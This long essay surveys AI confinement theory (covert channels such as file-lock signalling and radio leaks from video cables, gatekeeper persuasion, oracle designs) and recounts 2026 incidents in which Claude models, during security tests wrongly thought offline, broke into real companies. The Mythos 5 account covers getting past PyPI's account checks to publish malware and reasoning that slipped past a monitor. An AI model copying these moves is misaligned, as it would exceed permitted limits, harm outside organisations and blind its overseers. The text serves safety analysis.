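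Early users of MHS are connecting more machines at once. At Carnegie Mellon, an agent coordinated a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robot arm and cameras across three computers with incompatible software. It tested the effects of different drug doses about three times faster than before. A student at the University of Washington had an agent watch a machine that copies DNA and stop it at the right moment. At Genentech, a biotechnology company, Claude ran a standard protein measurement but treated errors caused by foam in the samples as software bugs until researchers steered it towards a physical explanation. These short accounts come from partners that Anthropic chose, so they are better evidence of what agents can do with such equipment than of how often they succeed.

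Another system puts a stricter check between the model and the equipment. QLab's *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?* describes an agent that writes code for experiments on trapped ions, the charged atoms that some quantum computers use. No command reaches the hardware without an authorisation token tied to the command's exact contents. A person can issue the token, or the system can run the agent's code in a simulation and issue one if every operation stays within preset limits. Under these rules, the agent wrote calibration routines. With some guidance from an operator, it also cancelled magnetic noise from the power supply, so that an ion kept its quantum state for about 1.5 milliseconds instead of 0.18.

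The researchers attacked the check with more than 1,900 scripts. It approved all the legitimate calibration scripts in the test and blocked many unsafe ones. Some scripts got through because protection depended on how the operator had set the limits, and others exposed gaps that the researchers have not closed yet.

### What limits physical reach now

Speed is still a limitation of the models. In one test by Galbot Team, 30 seconds of simulated walking took 250 calls to GPT-6 Astra, averaging 39.86 seconds each:

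250 × 39.86 s ≈ 9,965 s

This is about two and three quarter hours, and the simulated robot stayed frozen in mid-step during each call, when a real one would have fallen over. Berman and colleagues estimated that balancing a legged robot directly takes about 83 commands a second, at least 200 times as many as the models they tested could give. Slowness matters much less for a laboratory arm fixed to a bench, because it can stop between commands without falling.

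A model can also get around its slowness by writing a program, as Claude did for QuEra's laser. This helps when the model can work out in advance what the program should do and can practise on the equipment. It doesn't help much when events are unpredictable, as in a kitchen where a child might run past.

Reliability, too, is partly limited by the model, and newer models succeeded more often in the robot tests. But physical mistakes are often harder to repair than software errors. The retry formula for computer use assumed that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. A robot that drops an egg may not get a second attempt, and a dropped bottle may roll somewhere harder to grasp.

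The number of connected machines doesn't depend on the model's skill. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, suggests that agents may soon be able to use any physical robot and any device connected to the internet. That goes further than current practice, since MHS is still a research preview and can't operate equipment that lacks a programming interface. An Anthropic employee told Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI*, that the company is working with manufacturers to add interfaces to new products and MHS connections to existing ones. Tecan, which makes liquid handlers, and the robot-arm maker Universal Robots both plan to support the standard. A software update could then let agents operate machines that laboratories already own, even if neither the models nor the robots improve.

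People still have to bring samples and chemicals to connected machines, replace broken parts and clean up spills. At QuEra, Claude could not diagnose faults in the physical equipment, according to noze's *Model Hardware Standard*. A laboratory that runs overnight without staff therefore depends on people during the day, and they may notice an experiment that nobody ordered. More capable models would need less help with diagnosis but would still need people to deliver supplies.

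Safety interlocks stop a machine when it reaches a set limit. They restrict even a very capable model if they are separate from the software the model can change. MHS enforces a device's limits and emergency stops at the hardware interface, whatever the model outputs. But somebody has to set the limits correctly, and limits on individual devices don't cover everything the devices can do together. For example, a robot arm and a liquid handler can collide while each stays within its permitted range. An interlock on temperature or speed doesn't check what a laboratory is making.

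Another kind of protection is to train the model to refuse harmful requests. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of the several hundred prompts in DeepMind's new test of disguised requests to robots. This protection depends on the model's behaviour, so it offers no independent protection if the operator is worried about the model itself.

Williams points out that the largest models don't fit on a robot and have to control it over a network. If the robot waits for each new command, an operator can therefore stop it by cutting its connection to the model. Cutting the connection would not stop QuEra's laser program, which runs on the laboratory's own equipment. To take back control of a machine, an operator also has to find and stop any programs the model has left running on it.

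## What the arguments about confinement assume

An operator who can cut a connection or set a machine's limits has some control over a model without knowing anything about its aims. The case for confinement builds on this and rests on four premises:

1. A system can do harm only by affecting something outside itself.
2. Every such effect passes through a channel, such as a cable, a screen or a motor.
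3. The operators can limit the channels or check what passes through them.
4. The operators will keep the channels limited.

If all four premises are true, people can safely run, study, question and try to correct a system whose aims are unknown or even hostile, as long as its reach R stays inside the permitted set A. Most people who have written about confinement reject at least one of the premises, but they disagree about which one.

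### Harm outside the system

The premise that harm needs an outside effect is nearly true by definition, but a conscious AI system could itself be harmed without one. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed in 2010 that developers create the first advanced AI systems inside virtual worlds and observe them there. He added that if the systems were conscious, switching off their world would be a form of genocide, and he suggested slowing it down instead. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom calls harm to minds inside a computation "mind crime". Nobody knows whether AI systems can be conscious, so it is unclear how much this exception matters.

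### Finding every channel

A computer can't affect anything it has no physical connection with, so it is hard to dispute that every effect passes through a channel, but listing all the channels is difficult. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) tried to list them for an ordinary business problem, in which a customer runs another company's program on private data and wants to stop the program from passing the data to that company.

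Lampson described three kinds of channel. Storage channels are files and other records that the program can write and the owner can read. Legitimate channels are outputs that the owner has to receive, such as the bill. Covert channels were never meant to carry information. For example, the program can slow down the whole computer in a pattern that another of the owner's programs detects.

A program that is only allowed to read files can still send messages. Some systems stopped one program from writing to a file while another had it open for reading. On these systems, a program could open a file to signal 1 and close it to signal 0, while the owner's program kept testing whether the file was free. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

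Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would be enough, but Lampson called this rule "quite impractical". He proposed instead that every program it calls must be either trusted or confined too. This rule applies to ChatGPT's code runner, which had no internet connection in 2023. Willison (2026), in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*, found in January that code running there still had no general internet access. But it could install packages through internal copies of the public registries, and a separate function could download files from some public addresses. Under Lampson's rule, OpenAI has to trust or confine those two services as well.

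Some channels don't involve software permissions. Bostrom suggested that an AI without a network connection might send radio signals by moving electricity around its circuits. In 2014, AirHopper, a program from Ben-Gurion University, similarly used a computer's video cable to send data by radio to a phone a few metres away, which needed special software to receive it. A covert channel needs a receiver. In Lampson's example the receiver was the program's owner, but a single AI in a sealed room has no obvious receiver. However, companies now run many copies of the same model, and one copy might detect another's signals.

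Lampson suggested limiting how fast a covert channel can carry data when closing it is impractical. By 1975 a security researcher commenting on his paper had concluded that closing such channels completely would slow computers down unreasonably. At one bit per second, a random 20-character password, which contains about 130 bits, would leak in just over two minutes. A model whose weights take up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, would need about 250,000 years to copy itself out. Limiting a channel's speed is therefore a good way to prevent a model's escape, but it does little to protect a secret such as a password.

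People can also get a model out of confinement by stealing its weights. A thief can run the copied weights on another computer without restrictions, even if the model never sent anything through its own channels. Confinement therefore has to protect the weights from theft as well as restrict the system itself.

### How much an answer can carry

Even a box with no accidental leaks has one deliberate opening, through which the AI system gives people its answers. Chalmers pointed out that a truly leakproof box would be pointless, because nobody could observe the system inside. The practical question is how narrow the opening can be.

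If a system has to choose among *N* possible answers, each answer carries at most log₂ *N* bits of information.

| Form of answer | Possible answers | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One of 16 fixed answers | 16 | 4 |
| A page of English, 3,000 characters | about 10⁹⁰⁰ | about 3,000 |

English text carries about one bit per character, because readers can often guess the next letter from the ones before it. If the page can contain any sequence of the 95 ordinary keyboard characters, the limit rises to about 6.6 bits per character, or nearly 20,000 bits for the page.

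Stuart Armstrong, who studied oracles at Oxford with Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, favoured very short answers for this reason. In one of his designs, the oracle picks from a short list that people have written in advance, so it can't compose a persuasive speech or hide a program in a blueprint. It can still pick the wrong answer, but people can work out beforehand what would follow from each answer on a list of sixteen, which they couldn't do for every page an oracle might write.

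By this measure, an ordinary chat window is a wide channel. A single page can hold a fraudulent email, a working computer program or an argument for giving the system more access. The persuasion experiments with shorter, slower replies, described earlier, give Armstrong's idea some support, though the AI still wrote free text.

Short answers also add up, and after 3,000 yes-or-no questions an oracle has sent as many bits as a page contains. An oracle that remembers earlier questions could choose its answers as parts of a longer plan. Lampson therefore required a confined program to keep no memory between calls, and Armstrong and his colleagues discussed resetting an oracle after each answer. A model by itself keeps no memory between calls, but a harness that saves the conversation gives it one.

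The number of bits in an answer doesn't measure the effect of acting on it. A click on a screen of 1,280 by 720 pixels selects one of 921,600 points, which takes only about 20 bits, but it can buy something. A one-bit answer can move money if a bank releases it whenever a system answers "yes". Narrow outputs protect people best if somebody considers the answer before anything else happens.

As another check, Bostrom suggested building several slightly different oracles and showing people an answer only if all of them agree. This suits short answers, because two honest oracles should give the same answer to a yes-or-no question. They would almost never write the same page word for word, so another program or person would have to judge whether two pages agreed. The check also fails if the oracles share an error or a harmful aim.

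Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, adapted Lampson's problem to AI in 2012. He defined it as keeping an intelligent system from exchanging information with the outside world, by legitimate or covert channels, unless the people in charge have authorised it. He proposed a protocol for this, but expected it only to delay the harm from a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) while people benefited from its answers.

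### How much a system can learn

Chalmers argued that confinement also has to limit what information the system receives. A system that understands human psychology can work out what would persuade people to release it. He thought a sufficiently advanced system could learn enough from human texts to do this even if nobody talked to it. He concluded that developers shouldn't give it such texts, and should remove any hints that people had designed its world.

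Today's chat models fail this condition before anyone uses them, because developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing, including work on computer security and confinement. Restricting a model's input can still keep it from learning facts about a particular user or laboratory, but it has already learned about human psychology from its training data.

In *That Alien Message* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, took an extreme position on how much a system could infer without such training. In this story, a very intelligent humanity discovers that it lives in a simulation and receives pictures from outside at long intervals. The beings outside think so slowly that the humans have ages to study each picture and eventually learn enough to escape. Yudkowsky then claimed that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would consider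 general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame.

In 2023 titotal, a physicist who writes under that name, disputed the claim. Titotal argued that a few frames can't single out general relativity, because much simpler rules explain the same pictures equally well. A rough calculation supports this. In the fifteenth of a second between the first and third frames of an ordinary video, an apple falls about

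½ × 9.8 × (1/15)² ≈ 0.022 m

or 2.2 centimetres. Near the Earth's surface, the corrections that general relativity makes to Newton's theory are a little under one part in a billion. Over this distance, they amount to roughly a tenth of the width of an atom. A pixel covering even a tenth of a millimetre couldn't show such a difference.

Yudkowsky claimed only that the reasoner would be considering the theory, not that it would be the leading hypothesis, so the two claims are compatible to that extent. But the difference matters for confinement. To escape, a system has to find out which of many possible worlds it is in, and more intelligence can't recover a detail that the data doesn't contain. A system that can ask for more pictures, or test its guesses by acting, is in a much better position than one that receives three frames.

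*I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy*, a post on LessWrong, argues for strictly controlling an AI's input. It proposes carefully selected training data and an improved version of WebAssembly, a format for running programs that gives them access only to functions the host provides. The post puts the probability of an AI learning virology from data that doesn't include it at zero, and expects no loss of performance. Zero is too strong, since people may overlook relevant material and a capable system may infer some facts from others. Such a sandbox could still keep out much that the system cannot deduce, but it would not restrict how the AI uses knowledge its operators choose to give it.

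### Persuading the guard

Even if the hardware is secure, the people who read a confined system's answers can usually let it out. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, raised this in 1993 in reply to Eric Drexler, who thought people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. *satchlj's shortform* quotes the passage, in which Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked at home by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over several years of their own time, the prisoner could devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally open the door. At that speed difference, a master who spends ten seconds reading a message gives the prisoner about 116 days to plan the next one.

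Yudkowsky tested a weaker version with human players in the AI-box role-play. One person plays a confined AI and another plays the gatekeeper, who alone can release it. They talk by text for at least two hours. The gatekeeper can refuse for any reason or none, but has to keep talking. The AI player can't offer real money, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release the AI doesn't count.

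The rules that Yudkowsky published in 2002 excluded some other outcomes, although he thought a real AI could obviously use them to get loose. One was the gatekeeper allowing the AI to send GET requests. In 2023, OpenAI limited ChatGPT's first browsing plugin to requests of this kind.

Yudkowsky won the first two games, with $10 and $20 at stake. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he reports three later games against people who offered thousands of dollars. He won one, lost two and then stopped playing. Three wins in five games give a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 95% for his true success rate. The players agreed to keep the conversations secret, so nobody else can judge the arguments or try them on other people. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

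Other players have also had mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported winning once as the gatekeeper and once as the AI, and called winning as the AI "ridiculously easy". Tuxedage then played the AI against the two people who had offered the most money, and lost both games.

The essay *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* compares the gatekeeper with a prison guard. Prisoners are sometimes cleverer than their guards, but guards rarely choose to release them, and the writer doubts that Yudkowsky could persuade one to do so in a few hours. However, a guard who released a prisoner would risk dismissal and prosecution for almost no benefit. Someone guarding an AI would also have a lot to lose, but the AI could offer far more than a prisoner can. Chalmers imagined it promising to cure diseases and end poverty. The games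 leave out both the penalty and the benefit, so they can't show which would influence a gatekeeper more.

These arguments also leave out organisations. Yudkowsky listed committees of gatekeepers as a variation for others to try. Suppose a committee has five members, each with an independent 60% chance of giving in. If all five must agree to release the AI, it gets out 8% of the time (0.6⁵). If any one of them can release it alone, it gets out 99% of the time (1 − 0.4⁵). The real figures would be less extreme, because an argument that persuades one member may persuade the others. But an operator can lower the risk by requiring all members to agree, without making any of them harder to persuade.

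The role-plays show that a determined gatekeeper can change their mind, and they suggest that relying on a single guard is unwise, but they don't show that confinement is useless. One person who played the gatekeeper and released the AI later wrote that they still supported confinement where it made sense.

### Tools, oracles and agents

Another proposal is to build a system that has no reason to escape. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised Yudkowsky's institute for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. A tool AI works something out and shows it to a person. For example, a map program suggests a route, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky thought this "ought to be our default picture" of advanced AI. Yudkowsky replied that building a safe tool AI would be difficult, and that developers might not choose to build one.

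Gwern Branwen, a writer and independent researcher, argued in 2016 that agents are worth more because they don't have to wait for a person, and that they can become more capable because they choose what to calculate and which data to collect. One participant in a 2023 LessWrong discussion, *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, credited Karnofsky with partly anticipating chat models but thought Gwern's prediction was proving more accurate, because people were turning those models into agents as fast as they could. The growth of agents since then strongly supports Gwern's economic argument.

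A simple program can turn an oracle into an agent. It queries the oracle for the available command that would best achieve some goal, then runs that command, in the same loop as the restaurant booking. On this view, an oracle is an agent that lacks only this program, which anyone with modest programming skills can write.

The opposing argument is about how the system chooses its answers. An agent chooses the output *y* that leads to the outcome it values most:

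*y* = argmax U(W(*y*))

Here W(*y*) is what the world will be like after the output, and U is how much the agent values that result. An oracle chooses the most accurate answer to a question *q*:

*y* = argmax T(*y*, *q*)

where T measures accuracy. The agent's best output depends on how people will react. If they are likely to refuse an honest request, it has a reason to make a misleading one. How people react has no place in the oracle's formula, so it gains nothing by manipulating them. Acting on an oracle's answer doesn't turn it into something that chose the answer for its effects.

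This difference can disappear if someone asks the wrong question. Suppose *q* is "Which actions are most likely to make this company the market leader?" The accurate answer may include deceiving regulators or stopping anyone from interrupting the plan, because those steps make success more likely. The oracle doesn't have the goal of carrying out the plan, but a harness that carries it out automatically will have much the same effects as an agent. This danger is much smaller when the question is whether a bridge design will hold.

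Some predictions change what they predict. If an oracle announces that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail, but the bank may survive if the oracle announces that it is safe. Either answer would be accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the oracle gives.

Armstrong designed what he called a counterfactual oracle to deal with this. On a small, random share of occasions, a machine erases the answer before anyone reads it, and people later find out what happened by other means. The oracle earns a score only on those occasions:

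reward = *e* × T(*y*, what happened)

where *e* is 1 if the machine erased the answer and 0 if somebody read it. The oracle therefore does best by predicting what would happen if nobody saw its answer, and it can't raise its score by influencing readers. The design works only for questions whose answers people can later check. They also have to do without the answer on the occasions that earn a score, and the prediction may be wrong once they act on it.

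Other critics doubt that the oracle's formula would describe a real system. *Oracle AI*, a page on the Alignment Forum's wiki, presents the argument that finding true beliefs among many false ones is an optimisation process with a goal. That goal doesn't have to concern the outside world. But Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, warned in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that an oracle could have a reason to escape in order to gain computing power or control the questions it receives. He still preferred oracles to agents. He wrote that if people knew superintelligence was only ten years away, they should build an oracle with no internet access and tightly restricted answers.

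An oracle was supposed to be safe because it would be optimized only for accuracy. Current chat models lack this property because developers train them partly on which answers people prefer, which also rewards an effect on the reader. This applies even to a chat model without tools, although it may look like an oracle.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and his colleagues proposed a different kind of system in 2025, which they call Scientist AI. It is meant to explain the world instead of acting in it, imitating people or pleasing them. One part generates theories that could explain the available data. Another answers questions by weighing those theories, so that it reports uncertainty when they disagree. For example, it could estimate the chance that an action *a* would cause harm, given data *D*:

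P(harm | *a*, *D*) = Σ P(harm | *a*, *t*) × P(*t* | *D*)

The sum runs over the theories *t*. Suppose an agent proposes to delete some old files. One theory, with 90% probability, is that nobody needs the files, in which case deleting them has a 1% chance of causing harm. Another, with 10% probability, is that they are the only backup, in which case the chance is 80%. The total chance of harm is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.8 ≈ 9%. If the operator has set a limit of 1%, the harness blocks the deletion, even though the files are probably useless.

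Bengio and his colleagues suggest using Scientist AI as a guard on ordinary agents and to help with scientific research. As a guard, it returns only a single number, which the harness compares with the limit. But that estimate depends on the system's theories, so a harm that none of them predicts will get through. The loop argument also applies to Scientist AI when it answers open questions, because nothing in its design would stop a company from asking it for the best next action, carrying it out and repeating.

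### Keeping the box closed

Cost and competition mostly determine whether operators will keep the channels limited. *Boxing might work but we wont use it* (Beren, 2023), published five weeks before ChatGPT plugins, was more hopeful about the technical side than was usual on LessWrong. Beren argues that developers can combine many independent safeguards, and that even a superintelligence would have trouble defeating protections it knows little about, because it isn't omniscient. Beren nevertheless expects that people won't use boxing.

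An earlier dispute on LessWrong about WebGPT shows why developers are reluctant to confine their systems. WebGPT was a 2021 system that OpenAI trained to answer questions by searching the web and following links. One critic said that reinforcement learning on the internet, which trains a system by rewarding success, was about the worst direction AI could take in terms of immediate risk. The critic didn't think that connecting GPT-3 itself was dangerous, but worried about where such work was heading. The project's leader replied that it was meant to explore ways of supervising AI and making it truthful. The web access that widened the system's reach was therefore also part of a safety project. Another participant concluded that organisations capable of building advanced AI don't confine their systems.

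When ChatGPT plugins arrived in March 2023, some people on LessWrong blamed the safety community. One commenter said that Yudkowsky had argued persuasively that boxing would fail, and that technologists had then concluded they needn't bother with it. The commenter agreed that a box couldn't hold a superintelligence but wondered whether a strong campaign for boxing would have delayed plugins by a year or two. The commenter also thought it odd to complain that companies hadn't done something nobody had asked for.

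A second commenter replied that they had earlier proposed training a system on data without information about humans or computers, testing it in a sandbox and selling harmless products such as games. People worried about AI safety had objected that this wouldn't work at the highest levels of intelligence. Another critic compared partial confinement to playing chess against Stockfish, a very strong program. Stockfish could beat the critic when it played without its queen, but usually not when it also played without its rooks. Taking away enough of an AI system's options might likewise make it beatable.

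Others rejected this history. One wrote that people broadly agreed boxing couldn't contain steadily improving AI for long, but had never agreed that it was not worth doing in the meantime, since it might gain a few months or even years. Researchers at Yudkowsky's institute had also supported some forms of boxing. The evidence about private opinions is thin, but there was clearly no public campaign like the one the first commenter imagined.

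The critics had a point, because better confinement gives researchers much more time to study a system, even if it eventually escapes. If a system has a 5% chance of escaping each month, the chance that it stays confined for a year is 54% (0.95¹²). Reducing the monthly chance to 1% raises this to 89%. This calculation assumes that the monthly risk stays constant. The extra time is shorter if each new model is better at escaping, which was the original reason for pessimism.

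Even perfectly confining one AI system might not be enough if a competitor builds a similar system without confining it, because the unconfined system would still be dangerous. Delay is therefore most valuable if the operator uses it to learn something that other developers will adopt, or if governments impose similar limits on everyone.

Some people also came to think that strict confinement was less necessary. In a well-known example from 2017, a machine floods a room because its only goal is a full cauldron. In the 2023 discussion of Karnofsky's prediction, one commenter pointed out that ChatGPT usually interprets such requests with common sense, but warned that a model might still seek power or deceive people. Everyday experience with a helpful assistant makes it easier for people to give it more access, even though that experience provides little evidence about those rarer dangers.

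Economic pressure can undo confinement without the AI escaping, because operators gradually connect it to other systems to make it more useful. Yudkowsky's games assumed a gatekeeper who wanted to keep the AI confined and had to be persuaded to let it out, whereas a company selling an assistant wants to connect it to its customers' email.

### Where images, tools and automatic execution matter

Image input mainly affects how far operators can limit what a system learns. A screenshot of 1,280 by 720 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, contains about 22 million raw bits, compared with about 3,000 for a page of English. Most of those bits are redundant, but a photograph of an office can still reveal names, equipment and a password on a note that the user didn't mean to mention. Image input doesn't widen the output channel, and it adds little to the general knowledge of people that Chalmers worried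 about, because the model already has that knowledge from its training text.

Tools affect the output and make the channels harder to list. Each tool connects the system to another program, which the operators must then trust or confine under Lampson's rule. A tool with write access lets the system change something directly, and even a read-only tool can send text out in its requests. A search tool also lets the system look up information it lacks, which weakens the argument that limited input keeps the system ignorant.

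Automatic execution removes a human check from an existing channel. When a harness runs commands without asking, the model doesn't have to persuade a gatekeeper, and confinement can no longer rely on people considering an answer before acting on it. Automatic execution also turns an oracle's answers into actions, whatever purpose the oracle chose them for.

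## Test systems that were thought to be offline and were not

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, and the people running the tests believed this too, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. To confine a system, operators must be able to limit its channels, and here they had unknowingly left a major one open.

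### The exercises and the search

All four tests were capture-the-flag exercises, a common way to measure hacking skill. The model gets a fictional scenario and must break into a target machine to retrieve a secret piece of data called the flag. Irregular, a company that builds such tests, supplied the environments. The models ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, because Anthropic wanted to measure what they could do. The prompts set no limits on where to look for the flag.

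Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and had found three incidents by the next day, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It searched 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The incidents involved six of these runs, and in four of the six Claude attacked the same company. The earliest incident dated from April, about three months before the search. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular said its own investigation was continuing.

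In August, while collecting transcripts (the written records of runs) for an outside review, Anthropic found another set from runs with internet access. It contained a fourth incident, from January, that the earlier search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those.

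Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding the known cases is a useful check on the method, but it doesn't show that the method would catch a case that looked different.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The total includes runs in which the model may never have had a connection, so this ratio isn't the rate at which models attack real systems when they can.

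### What the models reached

| Model | What happened in the exercise | What the model reached | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model accidentally made its target unreachable | A third party's machine and one person's personal information | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The model couldn't find the flag, and a real company had nearly the same name as the fictional one | Login details and several hundred rows of a live database | The company's system stopped responding, in the run Anthropic studied most closely |
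| Internal research model | The target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours | One company's online application | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The scenario mentioned a software package that didn't exist | 15 systems that installed the model's package, and a security company's database | The session timed out |

The attacks used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and no complex vulnerabilities. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

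In three of the four cases, the model searched elsewhere after the intended exercise had stalled. The Opus 4.6 version first tried to end the task, but a mistake in Anthropic's harness kept the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. Anthropic later replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that let the model end a broken task without penalty. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of its target shutting down. A working way to stop might therefore have prevented that incident even with the connection open.

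### The obstacles Mythos 5 met

The Mythos 5 run shows that a model with a connection may still have to do a lot of work to change something through it. The exercise included setup instructions telling a fictional company's developers to install a Python package that nobody had registered on PyPI. Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the company to install it. Anthropic isn't sure whether the designers intended this solution.

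The model had reached the internet by about its 30th action and settled on the plan by its 69th. To publish anything, it needed a PyPI account, which required an email address. Getting an email address required a phone number, and it couldn't find a free one. It tried several ways of getting money to pay for a number, but they all failed. Unlike GPT-4 in the TaskRabbit test, it had no budget for hiring a person to help. Eventually it found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked.

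The model published the package at around action 1,400 of 1,881, so getting from the plan to publication took about 70% of the run. The phone check blocked some routes completely, but the model needed only one open route. Phone checks and fees work well against spammers, who need thousands of accounts and lose money if each one is expensive, but they work less well against an agent that needs one account and can keep trying for hours.

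The delay could still have been useful, because it gave a supervisor many chances to stop the run. But slowing an agent down protects much less when nobody is watching it, and Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the runs.

PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour. By then, 15 real systems had installed and run it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. One company's scanner exposed its login details, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the company's live database.

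The model had not targeted this company and had no information that it existed. Slopsquatting usually requires a developer to follow a model's advice, but here software installed the package automatically, without anyone at the company choosing to install it. The model could therefore reach every system that automatically runs new packages from PyPI, and anything those systems' login details could open, none of which would have been on a list of the machines in the exercise.

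### Operational failure or misalignment

In July Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The prompts had given the models false information, and capture-the-flag exercises require them to attack something. Designers often make these exercises realistic, so realistic details don't clearly show that a target is real. The research model, the newest of the three models then known to be involved, had also stopped once it recognised a real company.

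By September, Anthropic had changed its view. It found two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. It also wrote that its July claims about what Claude believed had been too strong, because they were based only on what Claude said it believed.

Most of the evidence comes from Mythos 5. Early in the run, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. When security scanners began installing the package, it described them as scripted actors in the exercise.

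Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled new evidence as real in only 1% of cases.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the model, because the separate copies hadn't been told they had no internet access. But enough evidence can outweigh a false statement in a prompt. If the prompt made a simulation 1,000 times as likely as the real internet, ten independent clues, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, would bring the odds to about even, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. These clues couldn't rule out a perfect replica of the internet, which would produce the same ones. Still, Mythos 5 published malware without first testing systematically whether it was in a replica.

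Anthropic's editing experiments are better evidence of recklessness. Researchers replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays with or without these signs. When researchers added a line explicitly stating that the host was on the public internet, the model always stopped trying to upload the package by its original route, but in 22% of these replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

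Whether Mythos 5 was insincere is much less certain. It admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when researchers described the question as a private note, and in 13% otherwise. Tools for examining the network's internal activity showed some signs of unstated doubt, but Anthropic considers those results weak.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that it had reached a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added a notice that access was not permitted, the share of replays in which the model interacted with the company's site fell from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining interactions only involved reading. A direct note from the operator reduced the share to zero. Opus 4.7 would probably have done less damage if its prompt had stated which systems it could attack.

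The research model's decision to stop, which had supported Anthropic's July view, also proved unreliable. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts.

Anthropic found no single cause. It suspects that models tend to conclude they are in a simulation because many of their training tasks are simulations. Anthropic had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with tasks that rewarded the model for accepting a legitimate obstacle. It released the version without those tasks because employees found it more usable, and it now calls leaving out the tasks a mistake.

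The two readings call for different remedies. If the failure was operational, closing the connection fixes it. If the models were also misaligned, they might cause similar harm wherever they have access, including access that an operator gave them on purpose. Even in September, Anthropic wrote that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It found no sign that any model had a goal beyond its task or tried to hide what it did. A system can therefore exceed its intended limits without the goal of escaping that most arguments for confinement assume.

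Biased reasoning also makes supervision harder. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it treated the model's statements that it was in a simulation as true. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. Anthropic's newer live monitors reliably caught the behaviour.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate the four incidents, initially for eight weeks, but had published no findings by early December. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers a different document and is based only on that document. Most analysis of the incidents therefore still comes from Anthropic, which made the models, although it has published the Mythos 5 transcript for others to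 examine.

### Testing newer models

To test whether other models would do the same, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. In 82% of 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outside system. The rate was 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

The newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but not better than every older one. Opus 4.6 had a rate of 21% and Opus 4.7 had 22%. These results don't fit the pattern Anthropic tentatively saw in July, that more advanced models responded more appropriately. The improvement was clearer in a separate test of whether models would try to cross the boundary of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 tried in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

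Anthropic warns against treating these rates as predictions. An automated auditor ran the exercise and tried to draw out bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often an impossible task with unclear permissions arises in ordinary use. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was a simulation, which was true this time. A model that would stop on the real internet could therefore get a bad score.

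In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran their own simulated versions of an incident at the institute. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. The researchers recommend that evaluators count undesired behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

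### When the internet was open on purpose

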